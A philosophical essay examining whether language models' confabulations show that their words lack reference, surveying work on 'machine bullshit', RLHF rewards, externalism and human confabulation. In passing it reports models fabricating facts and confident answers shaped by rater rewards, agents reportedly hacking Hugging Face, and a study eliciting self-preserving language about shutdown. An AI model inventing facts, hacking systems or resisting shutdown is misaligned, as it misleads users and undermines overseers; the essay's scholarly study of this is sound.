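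The second reply is that ChatGPT may be a hard bullshitter after all. Its developers refined it by a process much like artificial selection, which gives a thing a function, and some philosophers explain intentions in terms of functions. ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. So if it has anything like an intention, it is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and purposes, which misrepresents what it is doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and wants in order to predict what it will do. They claim that treating ChatGPT as a bullshitter yields better predictions than treating it as a hallucinator. They admit that these arguments depend on controversial views about mind and meaning.

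The supposed pretence is not very consistent. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz) quotes ChatGPT output from 2023 that contains the phrase "As an AI language model", which discloses that the text does not come from a person. The reply to Schwartz is a better example of pretence, because the statement that Varghese "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw presented a guess as the result of a lookup.

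The appeal to functions also creates a problem for defenders of the missing-reference argument. Hicks, Humphries and Slater note that naturalistic philosophers connect functions to *intentionality*, the property mental states have of being about something. Anyone who says that selection gives ChatGPT an intention to deceive is relying on the kind of explanation others use for how a state comes to be about the world, so it would be odd for them to reject that explanation for reference.

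Liang, Hu and colleagues accept more of this in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) than Hicks, Humphries and Slater do. They treat models as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, counting the outcomes a model prioritises as its effective intent and its internal representation of reality as its effective belief. Their account is therefore inflationary, although critics use the same word to deflate claims about models.

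Fisher (2024) instead tries to define bullshit without appealing to a mind. She grants that indifference can be a mere absence of attitude. But a bullshitter also has to say something, and on the standard view that takes intentions. Pebbles that happen to spell "hi", for example, don't greet anyone. She therefore proposes *mindless bullshitting*, in which a system answers a fact-seeking question with a statement it has not first checked for truth. The criterion is whether the system has some procedure for checking.

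In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such incident. The output described a garden party in the summer of 1992, where Major fell into a pond hidden by foliage and emerged soaked but good-natured. In November the same prompt produced a reply that no such event was on record. She first suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its output, but other users could still get the false story, so the change may have been luck. If a model really did check against outside sources, she argues, it would no longer be bullshitting, even when poor sources led to a false answer, just as a person who repeats a sincere mistake is not bullshitting.

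This is a better account than the argument by cases, because it makes bullshitting depend on something that can be present or absent in a machine. But it may require too much. Most people who say that Paris is the capital of France don't assess the sentence first. They remember it, and if they ever checked it, they did so years ago. If a reliable memory is enough for a person, training that has made a model reliable on some topic might be enough for the model, at least on that topic.

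Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, holds that earlier replies, including Fisher's, don't fully answer Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms. In a shorter piece for Times Higher Education, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, he gives two reasons for rejecting the label, one of which is that bullshit needs an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to its truth but isn't bullshitting. Hicks, Humphries and Slater deliberately dropped the motive requirement, so they would have to accept that the actor is a soft bullshitter or explain the difference. Fisher's definition explains it, because nobody goes to a rehearsal to get a factual question answered.

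Routledge's other reason is that a system can track the truth indirectly. A compass needle responds to the Earth's magnetic field and so helps people find geographic north. Likewise, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the one that makes the sentence true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that ChatGPT tracks truth indirectly but add that it does so only "incidentally". That description seems wrong for a compass and at least doubtful for a product that people pay to answer questions. A compass also misleads badly near the magnetic pole, because the directions of magnetic and geographic north differ greatly there, but the needle is no more indifferent to north there than it is elsewhere.

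### Indifference is not missing reference

Human bullshitters still refer to things. In Fisher's example, a politician tells a crowd that the people make their town the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether the credit belongs to the people or to the natural resources. "This town" still refers to the town, because otherwise the politician would not be making a claim about it to be careless about.

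A word can also fail to refer when the speaker cares about the truth. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Mercury's orbit that there was a planet closer to the Sun, which came to be called Vulcan. There is no such planet, so the name referred to nothing, even though Le Verrier surely cared whether the planet existed.

"Vulcan" is one empty name in otherwise ordinary speech, whereas the missing-reference argument is about all of a model's words. If none of them referred to anything, the model's sentences about the world would be neither true nor false, so it could hardly be concerned with their truth and would in that sense be indifferent to it. But evidence that a system is indifferent to truth isn't evidence that its words lack reference, just as the second car dealer's patter isn't evidence that "gearbox" lacks a meaning.

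Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe it as widely agreed that ChatGPT's sentences are typically meaningful. Their definition of bullshit more or less requires this, because it concerns indifference to the truth of an utterance, and an utterance without content can't be true or false. In a footnote they consider the view that the output is meaningless because it lacks communicative intentions, and they reply that we could still talk about it as if it expressed propositions. They are less clear about this elsewhere, where they quote with approval Shah and Bender's sentence about models "only manipulating the form of language", but the argument by cases doesn't depend on that quotation.

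Magnus and colleagues describe how such talk might work. They doubt that chatbots have beliefs or can make assertions, but they accept for the sake of argument that users can treat the output as if it were testimony about the world. A friend who tells you to look up from Orion's belt is using a fictional hunter to direct you to real stars. In the same way, a reader can pretend that a chatbot's sentence is an assertion and then check whether it is true. (They argue that this fails for apologies, because you learn nothing beyond the chatbot by pretending that it is sorry.) In the Avianca case, a reader who pretends this treats "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" exactly like the name of a genuine precedent, but finds only the genuine one when looking both up. So even someone who denies that the model itself refers to anything can distinguish its true output from its false output, and has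 to explain the difference in some other way.

The bullshit account therefore doesn't need the first half of the missing-reference argument, and it doesn't repair the second half. A bullshitter may have the means of aiming at truth and not use them, like a student who could have done the reading but bluffs through the seminar, whereas the bridging premise was that a system without reference has no such means. If the comparison with a bullshitter is right, the fault lies in the model's aim, and developers can in principle train for a different one. Bender and Koller claimed that no amount of further training on form would help.

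### A reward for sounding sure

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, traces the indifference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of post-training. Human raters pick the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer a full and confident answer to "I don't know", training pushes the model towards confident answers whether or not it has any basis for them. DeVilling counts a statement as bullshit when its force depends on the reward for impressing an audience rather than on the evidence. This can happen without anyone intending anything, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter".

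In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo and got the answer 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that the model had no real-time access, the next output was an apology conceding the point. The model had no clock, and that would have been true whether or not "Tokyo" referred to Tokyo. With a clock, it could have given the right time even if the word referred to nothing. Another example is less persuasive. A user asked for code using "the hypothetical library 'FastJSON'", so the plausible code the model produced was a reasonable response, although the output also included an invented claim that the library was significantly faster than the standard one.

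DeVilling separates this fault from poor calibration. Suppose a model assigns 70 per cent confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its calibration on those questions is perfect. But if every answer reads "The answer is X", a reader who trusts them all will be wrong 30 per cent of the time without any warning. DeVilling proposes a ratio to capture the problem:

Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]

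The numerator of Φ is the expected assertiveness of the wording, judged by its hedges and qualifiers, and the denominator is the expected strength of the evidence for the claim. A value near 1 means the two are in proportion, and a value far above 1 means the model is overclaiming. DeVilling concedes that measuring evidence support is an unsolved problem, so for now Φ is more a goal than a metric. We can still learn something about the diagnosis from it, because computing Φ would not require settling whether the model's words refer.

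If DeVilling is right, the reward is to blame for confabulation, rather than the learning of form. The proposed remedy is therefore to ask raters to value honest admissions of ignorance and mark down unjustified confidence. *The Polite Liar* briefly mentions "structural non-reference" in a comparison with work inspired by the philosopher Jacques Derrida, but its argument about rewards doesn't depend on that idea.

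*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no new data. Liang and colleagues found some experimental support for the mechanism. In small Llama models, training for user satisfaction weakened the connection between what the models asserted and what they internally rated as true. But this reward can't be the source of all confabulation, because the small text model whose false citation link Karpathy discussed in 2015 was trained only to predict text, without human feedback. Human feedback may still explain why a chatbot answers confidently when it could have abstained.

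DeVilling also overstates the case by writing that the raters' preferences don't encode truth at all. A rater who sees Berlin given as the capital of France will presumably prefer an answer that says Paris, and the reward model will learn something from that. The same rater has no way to notice a wrong birthday for an obscure computer scientist, and may well prefer the answer that supplies one. The reward therefore depends on the truth only where raters know it or look it up.

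## Does confabulation show that reference is missing?

Suppose a chatbot's biography of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano contains the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna". He taught in Turin, so the sentence seems false. But if "Peano" refers to nobody in that sentence, the sentence is neither true nor false, wherever Peano taught, and so it can't be a fabrication. If the sentence is false, something must have connected the word "Peano" to Peano.

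This is a dilemma for anyone who treats invented facts as evidence that a model's words lack reference. The evidence consists of falsehoods, and a falsehood needs the reference that the conclusion denies. Koch (2025) makes the general point in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that we can assess claims as true or false only because their words refer to things. The Peano sentence comes from Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models*. They don't believe that models' words refer, but they worry that anyone who denies reference is no longer entitled to call the false parts of such a biography false.

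### False only to a reader

A deflationist's best reply is that the output is false only as readers interpret it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take this position in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, where they describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions help to decide what her words mean. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. Her sentence would be true if "bat" meant the equipment, but most people would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages and only the speaker's attitudes settle which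 one is in use. They argue that models have no such attitudes, so the output of models has no meaning. On this view, readers who understand the output are like someone who finds an English sentence in the trail of an ant and pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning".

This escapes the dilemma, because "Peano taught in Bologna" is then false only within the pretence. But true output is then as meaningless as false output, as it also is on Shah and Bender's view that any meaning comes from the reader. Counting mistakes therefore can't show whether output has meaning, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument would be as strong if chatbots were never wrong.

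They do appeal to hallucination at one point. When Sita gives directions to New York University, she may choose among several wordings, but all of them express the same belief. A model that samples its words can give inconsistent answers to the same question, some true and some false, and this suggests to them that no belief or intention lies behind any of the answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai are an example. But a person who had to guess a stranger's birthday three times would probably also give three dates. The variation is a sign that the model has no settled information about the date, but it leaves open whether "Adam Kalai" refers to anyone when the model uses it.

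This view also creates a problem for the public. Baggio and Murphy complain that it shifts the burden of truth onto readers and leaves only competing interpretations to judge the output against. A company whose chatbot called an innocent person a criminal could say that the accusation existed only in its customers' pretence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that readers mostly agree on the natural interpretation, because they all apply the conventions of English. That is a fair answer, but externalists think those public conventions, and the history behind them, give the words their reference.

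It is also plausible that something without intentions can state a truth. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to state truths, and it does so when it works. If it is broken, the display is false rather than meaningless. The same essay describes an imagined father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and a bank. An automatic message from the bank to "SAMUEL" refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The bank's records and the design of its system determine which one, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a speaker's intention settles such ambiguities.

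### Words with a history

The best-known argument that language models' words refer comes from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They begin with ants that happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" just as a friend, Luke, texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

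Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. He has no experience of Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If reference depended on beliefs, Luke's "Peano" should refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. But the message is a false claim about Peano, so something other than Luke's beliefs must fix the reference. Mandelkern and Linzen say this is the word's natural history, the chain of uses that leads from Luke through the article and earlier speakers back to Peano.

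They support this with two examples from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had been talking about. The other example is a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches. If she points to an elm and calls it a beech, she is wrong, and she could only be wrong if her word "beech" already referred to beeches.

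In reply to the octopus argument, Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's training text consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use", not bare form. Luke's case shows that a word's history can count even if the speaker doesn't know it, and the same may be true for a model. On this view, the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though he couldn't recognise one.

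They don't claim to have settled the matter. They say the answer depends on whether a model's use of "Peano" connects to earlier uses in the right way, as the use of a new member of a speech community does. They think models look closer to Luke than to the ants, because models take part in fairly normal conversation. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact and has learned to use it competently. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, but a sceptic will say that we accept this because Izzy is human.

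Luke's case matters for confabulation because it shows that someone can refer successfully and still be wrong. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models may have a limited, inherited kind of reference, but points out that a chain of past uses doesn't explain how a model selects and combines what it has learned about a name. The chain might settle that "Peano" refers to Peano without making "Turin" any more likely than "Bologna" as the next word.

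### Is a history enough?

According to Saul Kripke, the philosopher who introduced the idea of the chain, a name keeps its reference at each link only if the speaker intends to use it as the person they got it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is causally connected to the emperor but doesn't refer to him when calling the aardvark by that name.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that Mandelkern and Linzen's quick argument leaves this out, and that history alone isn't enough. His argument concerns what counts as an explanation. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis, and José and Maryan do not. If José and Maryan never had syphilis, "He had untreated syphilis" explains why John has paresis and they don't, because it states a difference between him and them.

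The test gives a mixed result for "water". It can explain why the word refers to H₂O and not XYZ, because only H₂O figures in the word's history on Earth. But every sample of H₂O that anyone ever called "water" also contained oxygen, so the same history can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not oxygen. Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could settle this, but chemists use the word differently for a warm bath and for an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. Something other than a bare causal history has to pick out the right uses.

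Ostertag is right that history alone doesn't fix what a word refers to. But this is as much a problem for people as for models, and whatever made "water" refer to H₂O rather than oxygen did so before anyone built a language model. A later user of the word, human or not, only has to continue the existing use. So the serious question is whether continuing it requires an intention. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts both conditions.

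Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention would have to be very undemanding, since small children refer without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether models have it. Koch argues that models can do without it. In a later paper, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, he says that Kripke needed the intention to rule out cases like the aardvark, because people can choose to start a new use for an old name. Developers build a model to continue the uses in its training text, so that design, rather than an intention, keeps the model's use of a name continuous with earlier uses.

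*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* disputes this description of training. According to the essay, training treats the text only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. The essay still concludes that a model's output has meaning and truth-value, because the model's designers wanted it to produce true answers and largely succeeded. The disagreement is over which human purposes give the output its meaning.

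Hattiangadi and Schoubye have two further objections to inherited reference. The first is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the first step of processing, but later steps combine each word with its context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT in which the representations of an ambiguous word clustered by sense. The second objection imagines a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same output, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model can't be sensitive to meaning. That may be so, but people on Earth and Twin Earth also have matching beliefs and say the same things, and their word "water" still refers to a different liquid on each planet.

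Baggio and Murphy reject the whole framework. They are internalists, who hold that meaning comes from the way a speaker's mind organises the world. In their view, people, not words, refer to things, and they do so by using words with intentions and a mental model of the world. Someone can say "The previous emperor of Kansas is about to announce their new mixtape" without presupposing that Kansas ever had an emperor. They add that externalism suits names and words like "water" much better than words like "democracy" or "love", and that it is unclear where "here" would be when a chatbot produces the word.

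The point about scope is good, but it matters less for court cases and dates of birth, which mostly involve names. The general claim is a bigger problem for the missing-reference argument than for its opponents. Baggio and Murphy suspect that neither people nor machines can have direct referential contact with the world. If people lack it too, its absence can't explain why models fabricate more than people do. Baggio and Murphy would point instead to the mental structures that people have and models lack, but that explanation is about minds, not reference.

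They also need some way to call a model's output false, so they suggest that a model's summary of physics papers can be *about* electrons even though the model doesn't refer to electrons. The summary is about electrons in the sense that it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it. This seems a reasonable compromise. Being about electrons in this sense is enough for anyone to check the summary for errors, so those errors give no reason to go further and deny that the text is about anything.

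### Meaning from conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply to the octopus argument differently. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, they accept that models may lack reference but deny that meaning depends on it. They list terms that have no referent but that people still understand, such as "perpetual motion machine", "aphid-sized accordion" and "king of San Francisco". We can even reason about the king of San Francisco and conclude that he would live in the Presidio.

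Piantadosi and Hill think the same holds for ordinary objects. A country could make its postage stamps from clear glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who learned the term considered all these possibilities, so they can't have learned it as a list of actual stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that it gets delivered. The meaning of "stamp" lies in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", which philosophers call its conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of that role, important for some concepts and not for others. Since people's concepts shaped the text they wrote, a model that learns to predict the text can recover many of these relations.

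Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a pattern of relations doesn't by itself determine what it means. The rules for the word "and" also describe an electrical circuit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on, and the circuit doesn't refer to anything. The same pattern counts as logic only if the things it connects are already meaningful. This is a difficulty for the view that meaning consists entirely of roles, but Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models have some important aspects of meaning.

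Their account explains quite well how a confabulation can be so detailed. The invented case "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" played the role of a precedent in legal writing, and even had a docket number. But a real precedent plays the same role, so conceptual role alone can't distinguish the two. To distinguish them, a model needs information about which cases exist, like the information the librarian gets from the catalogue.

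### One invented case

The missing case does leave a name without a referent, which may be why fabricated citations seem to support the deflationary account. But the failure is limited to that name, "Varghese", as it was with Le Verrier's "Vulcan". The airline, the court and the three judges all exist. Their names have to refer to them for the output to describe a decision of that court against that airline, and people could discover that there was no such decision only because the output described one.

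Philosophers disagree about sentences that contain empty names, such as "Three judges decided Varghese." *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts Gottlob Frege's view that a sentence can express a thought without having a truth value, just as a phrase can have a sense without a referent. On Bertrand Russell's theory, the sentence about Varghese means that there is such a case and that three judges decided it, which is false. On either view, if the name of a real precedent replaced "Varghese," the sentence would be true or false in the ordinary way. If none of the model's words referred, replacing the name would make no difference.

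A newly invented name can still refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. The output described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think that the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. No earlier text used the name for him, so the description has to connect it to him. "Varghese" also came with a detailed description, but nothing fits it, whereas somebody fits the description of Starlight. That difference is a fact about France and the American courts, and it doesn't suggest that the model related to its words differently in the two cases.

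We also normally say that someone has invented a case only if their other words refer. If Mandelkern and Linzen's ants had spelled out "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" in the sand, nobody would accuse them of making up a precedent, as we would a law student who put the same words in an essay. A deflationist can reply that we speak of chatbots inventing things only as a convenient fiction, and ordinary usage can't prove that a model's words refer. But a deflationist who says this can't also use the inventions as evidence that reference is missing, because on that view the model hasn't invented anything.

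### People who confabulate

The term "confabulation" comes from studies of speakers who confabulate even though their words refer. If missing reference caused confabulation, these speakers should not confabulate, at least not for long or in large numbers.

Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory disorder that mostly affects heavy drinkers who lack the vitamin thiamine. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, AB, who came to hospital confused, unsteady and unable to move her eyes normally. Her confusion settled after treatment, but she still had serious memory loss, and for several weeks she confabulated about events in her life, facts about herself and general knowledge. Her confabulations about general knowledge are the most similar to chatbots' errors. Her doctors later found a cancer and concluded that its indirect effects had made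 the confabulation worse.

Many confabulations appear only when somebody asks a question. The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces this observation to 1901, when Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished dreamlike, spontaneous confabulations from those that seem to cover a memory gap. Patients often fill the gap with real memories from the wrong time. The Varghese decision likewise contained misplaced details from real cases. Healthy people can also confabulate this way.

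*Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools* reports that a list of confabulating behaviours, which carers fill in, distinguished Korsakoff patients from other patients with alcohol problems better than two older tests did. The carers knew the diagnoses, which may have influenced their scores. Still, both groups learned their language in the same world, so a difference in grounding can't explain why they differ, though a difference in memory might.

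Split-brain patients are a clearer case, because the experimenter knows exactly what information is missing. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. An image on the left of the visual field then reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. An image on the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and usually speech. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues in which a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene. When asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

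The experimenter asked the patient why he had chosen the shovel. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so the honest answer would have been "I don't know". Instead, according to *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*, he fabricated a plausible story from background knowledge, saying that he needed the shovel to clean the chicken coop. In another test, the right hemisphere received the written command "stand up". The patient stood, and when asked why, he said that he needed to stretch, which *A little history goes a long way* calls "pure confabulation". In the first test, the patient could see the shovel and knew what the word referred to, but he explained his choice without knowing about the snow.

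Healthy people do something similar in studies of choice blindness. Participants see two photographs of faces and choose the more attractive one. The experimenter hands them the photograph and asks for their reasons, but on some trials uses sleight of hand to give them the one they rejected. In the first experiment, participants reported the switch on only 13 per cent of those trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. On most of the other switched trials, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between these reasons and genuine ones in certainty, detail, emotion or complexity.

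The rate of missed switches depends on the method. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated 20 faces for likeability on a ten-point scale and then explained some of their ratings, three of which had been altered by three points. Participants missed the change on nearly 41 per cent of these trials. When later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one only 3 per cent of the time, so they hadn't simply forgotten. Measurements of pupil size in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also suggest that some people detect a switch without reporting it. Reasons for liking a face are harder to check than a citation, so these studies are a looser parallel to language models' confabulation than Korsakoff's syndrome is.

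Missing reference could still be a second cause of confabulation, found only in machines. But a speaker whose words refer can also confabulate, and in the split-brain experiments missing information is enough to explain the result.

A text can also be mostly true when its words have no reference of their own. An encyclopedia, for example, has no intentions or perception, and its words get whatever reference they have from the people who wrote it. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier that is running by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They argue that a model's new sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way and still be false. A simple program that swaps the names in existing sentences might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is meaningful but false.

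Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopy has meaning only because the machine preserves what was on the original, and that a language model is not a photocopier. They are right, and this is a good reason to trust the encyclopedia more. But the encyclopedia is reliable because its editors checked the entries and the printer reproduced them accurately. The encyclopedia itself does nothing to make its words refer, and this has never caused it to contain invented entries.

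### How much does a confabulation prove?

A symptom can still be evidence for one cause when it has other possible causes. A fever is some evidence of malaria, although most fevers have other explanations. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the symptom is when the cause is present than when it is absent.

Let N be the hypothesis that a model's words lack reference, R the hypothesis that they refer, and C the observation that the model confabulates. (To avoid the dilemma, C has to mean that the model produces text that readers would judge false. Otherwise N would make C impossible.) Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of N after the observation:

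P(N | C) = P(C | N) P(N) / [P(C | N) P(N) + P(C | R) P(R)]

Suppose, for illustration, that a language model whose words lack reference would confabulate with a probability of 0.99. If its words did refer, the probability might still be 0.95, because the model would have no information about most people's birthdays and training may well have rewarded it for guessing. Someone who starts with even odds on the two hypotheses and then sees the model confabulate gets a probability of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent, that reference is missing. That is an increase of only about one percentage point, even though confabulation was almost certain if reference was missing.

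More examples of confabulation add little evidence because they aren't independent of one another. If each were independent evidence of this strength, 54 of them would raise the probability above 90 per cent, and Charlotin's database has far more than that. But once we know that chatbots invent cases, we should expect another invented case on either hypothesis, so it hardly changes the probability.

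On the same numbers, a model that never confabulated would be much more informative. The probability of never confabulating would be 0.01 without reference and 0.05 with it, so the probability that reference is missing would fall from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. The exact figure depends heavily on how small those two probabilities are, but a deflationist who treats confabulation as inevitable has to accept the general point.

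Confabulation would be stronger evidence that reference is missing if it were rare in models whose words refer. If the probability that such a model confabulates were 0.10 instead of 0.95, observing confabulation would raise the probability that reference is missing from 50 to about 91 per cent. But nobody has an undisputed sample of models whose words refer, and the human cases give little reason to expect so low a figure for a system that has large gaps in its information and tends to answer every question.

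A more specific observation would also help, even if the deflationary account predicted it with less confidence. An observation with a probability of 0.6 if a model's words lack reference, and 0.1 if they have it, would raise the probability that they lack it from 50 to about 86 per cent. To find one, a deflationist would have to look at which things a model gets wrong and identify errors it would make because its words lacked reference, even when its training text contained all the information it needed.

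## Which error patterns does the account predict?

Deflationists disagree about whether their view predicts any particular errors. Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, says that the phrase "stochastic parrots" describes language models and is neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis. The argument is in the octopus paper, and because it is an argument of principle, readers can assess it without counting a chatbot's mistakes.

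In talks and interviews, Bender has been less cautious. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up* quotes her telling the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable." In a 2023 getAbstract interview, *If It Sounds Like Sci-Fi, It Probably Is*, she said that when output is true, it is true by chance and not by design. In a 2024 lecture covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she compared asking a language model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives one of 20 stock answers when shaken.

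The comparison with the toy suggests how often a chatbot's answers should be right. Someone who answered questions about the world's capitals by drawing a capital at random would be right about once in 195 tries, and any current chatbot does far better. So "by chance" can't mean by random guessing. "Not by design" is easier to defend, at least for pretraining, which doesn't select for truth. But something can be reliable without being designed. Tree rings match a tree's age although nobody arranged for them to record it, and a forester who counts them doesn't get the age right by luck.

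Hicks, Humphries and Slater, unlike Bender, claim that their account helps with prediction. They argue that thinking of ChatGPT as hallucinating leads people to try to correct its beliefs and improve its inputs, which has had limited success at best. They think people will be better at diagnosing when it will output falsehoods if they treat it as a hard bullshitter, one that misleads people about what it is doing. They don't say when it will do so, and their only specific prediction is that connecting a model to a database won't solve the problem.

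They consider two ways of connecting a model to a database. Developers can train the model on the database, which makes its output resemble the contents without ensuring a match, or let it query the database and build an answer from the results. But the model generates the query as it generates everything else, by estimating what a suitable one looks like, so it may request the wrong thing or misread the result. They cite tests in which GPT-4, connected to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha, improved only moderately and often failed to put a problem in a form the software accepted.

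This prediction can be tested by giving a model access to a reliable source. A model that was making up answers without regard for their truth may well continue to do so, whereas one that only lacked the facts should improve. But a model that looks up the wrong thing will also do badly, and the failures with Wolfram Alpha look more like that.

The forecast also leaves room to dismiss a successful fix. When Hicks, Humphries and Slater wrote, OpenAI was planning to train models to reason step by step. They doubted that this would completely solve the problem, and added that the result might be "some broader form of AI" rather than a large language model. Developers now routinely train models this way, as with Olmo 3's reasoning version, and people still call the results language models. If every successful fix turned a model into something else, no fix could count against the account.

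Others argue that the opposite view predicts better. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Goedecke (2026, *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*) argued that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as stochastic parrots. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, while others argued or refused to cooperate. He grants that both views fit these facts, but objects that the parrot view needs a new explanation for each behaviour. The hack has little to do with confabulation, and "human-like" may be compatible with too many behaviours, since people both cooperate and refuse. His objection is still fair, because almost any view can accommodate an error once somebody has found it.

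### A list of failures

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) predict error patterns in advance. They draw on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things through their involvement in a world of purposes, moods and time. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token gets its representation from its relations to other tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov think this makes the output fluent because it imitates the web of relations among things in human life. But they call the imitation "flat", because nothing in it rules out a continuation for being impossible in time or useless in practice.

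They therefore expect failures to cluster where a prompt requires something that only involvement in a world provides. They predict that a model will scramble the order of events, lose the mood of a scene, choose absurd tools, lose track of where things are, give people beliefs that don't fit their time and place, and assemble plausible pseudo-facts. They propose a kind of test for each failure and call the predictions falsifiable. Ideally, they say, researchers would run the tests on base models, so that post-training and retrieval can't hide the failures.

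The plan is better than the examples, which come from GPT-4. In one, a man without an umbrella reaches for sunscreen because the forecast is for heavy rain, which is certainly absurd. In another, John meets Sarah at a train station and gives her an assignment that she had requested by email. Ackermann and Emanuilov find this socially inappropriate, but it seems perfectly acceptable. They also fault a continuation in which a woman sitting alone in the dark wonders whether she has paid the gas bill, which may be bad fiction but isn't confabulation.

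In one example, a flashlight is in a drawer and batteries are on a shelf. Asked where the flashlight is, GPT-4 put it on the shelf next to the batteries. The answer was in the prompt, so missing information can't be the cause, and the error is a misreading rather than a confabulation. A lack of reference can't be the cause either, because the task doesn't require reference. If the prompt had read "The blick is in the dax. The wugs are on the fep. Where is the blick?", anyone could answer it without knowing what a blick is.

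Something similar applies to their leading example of scrambled time, a prompt that presents Aristotle as having learned from Galileo. They report that a model may play along and yet give the right dates when asked directly, so it had the information and didn't use it. To work out that a man who died in 322 BC didn't learn from a man born in 1564, a model only has to compare two numbers; it doesn't need a lived sense of history.

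Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested how twelve models respond to a statement about their shutdown. Each model received the statement ten times alone, ten times after a fictional history of reasoning, and ten times after a reminder that the model has no self or goals. The fictional history increased self-preserving language in ten of the twelve models, and the reminder reduced it in most. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute the increase to pressure towards coherence. But a text predictor should continue in the spirit of its prompt whether or not its words refer to anything, so the result doesn't bear on grounding.

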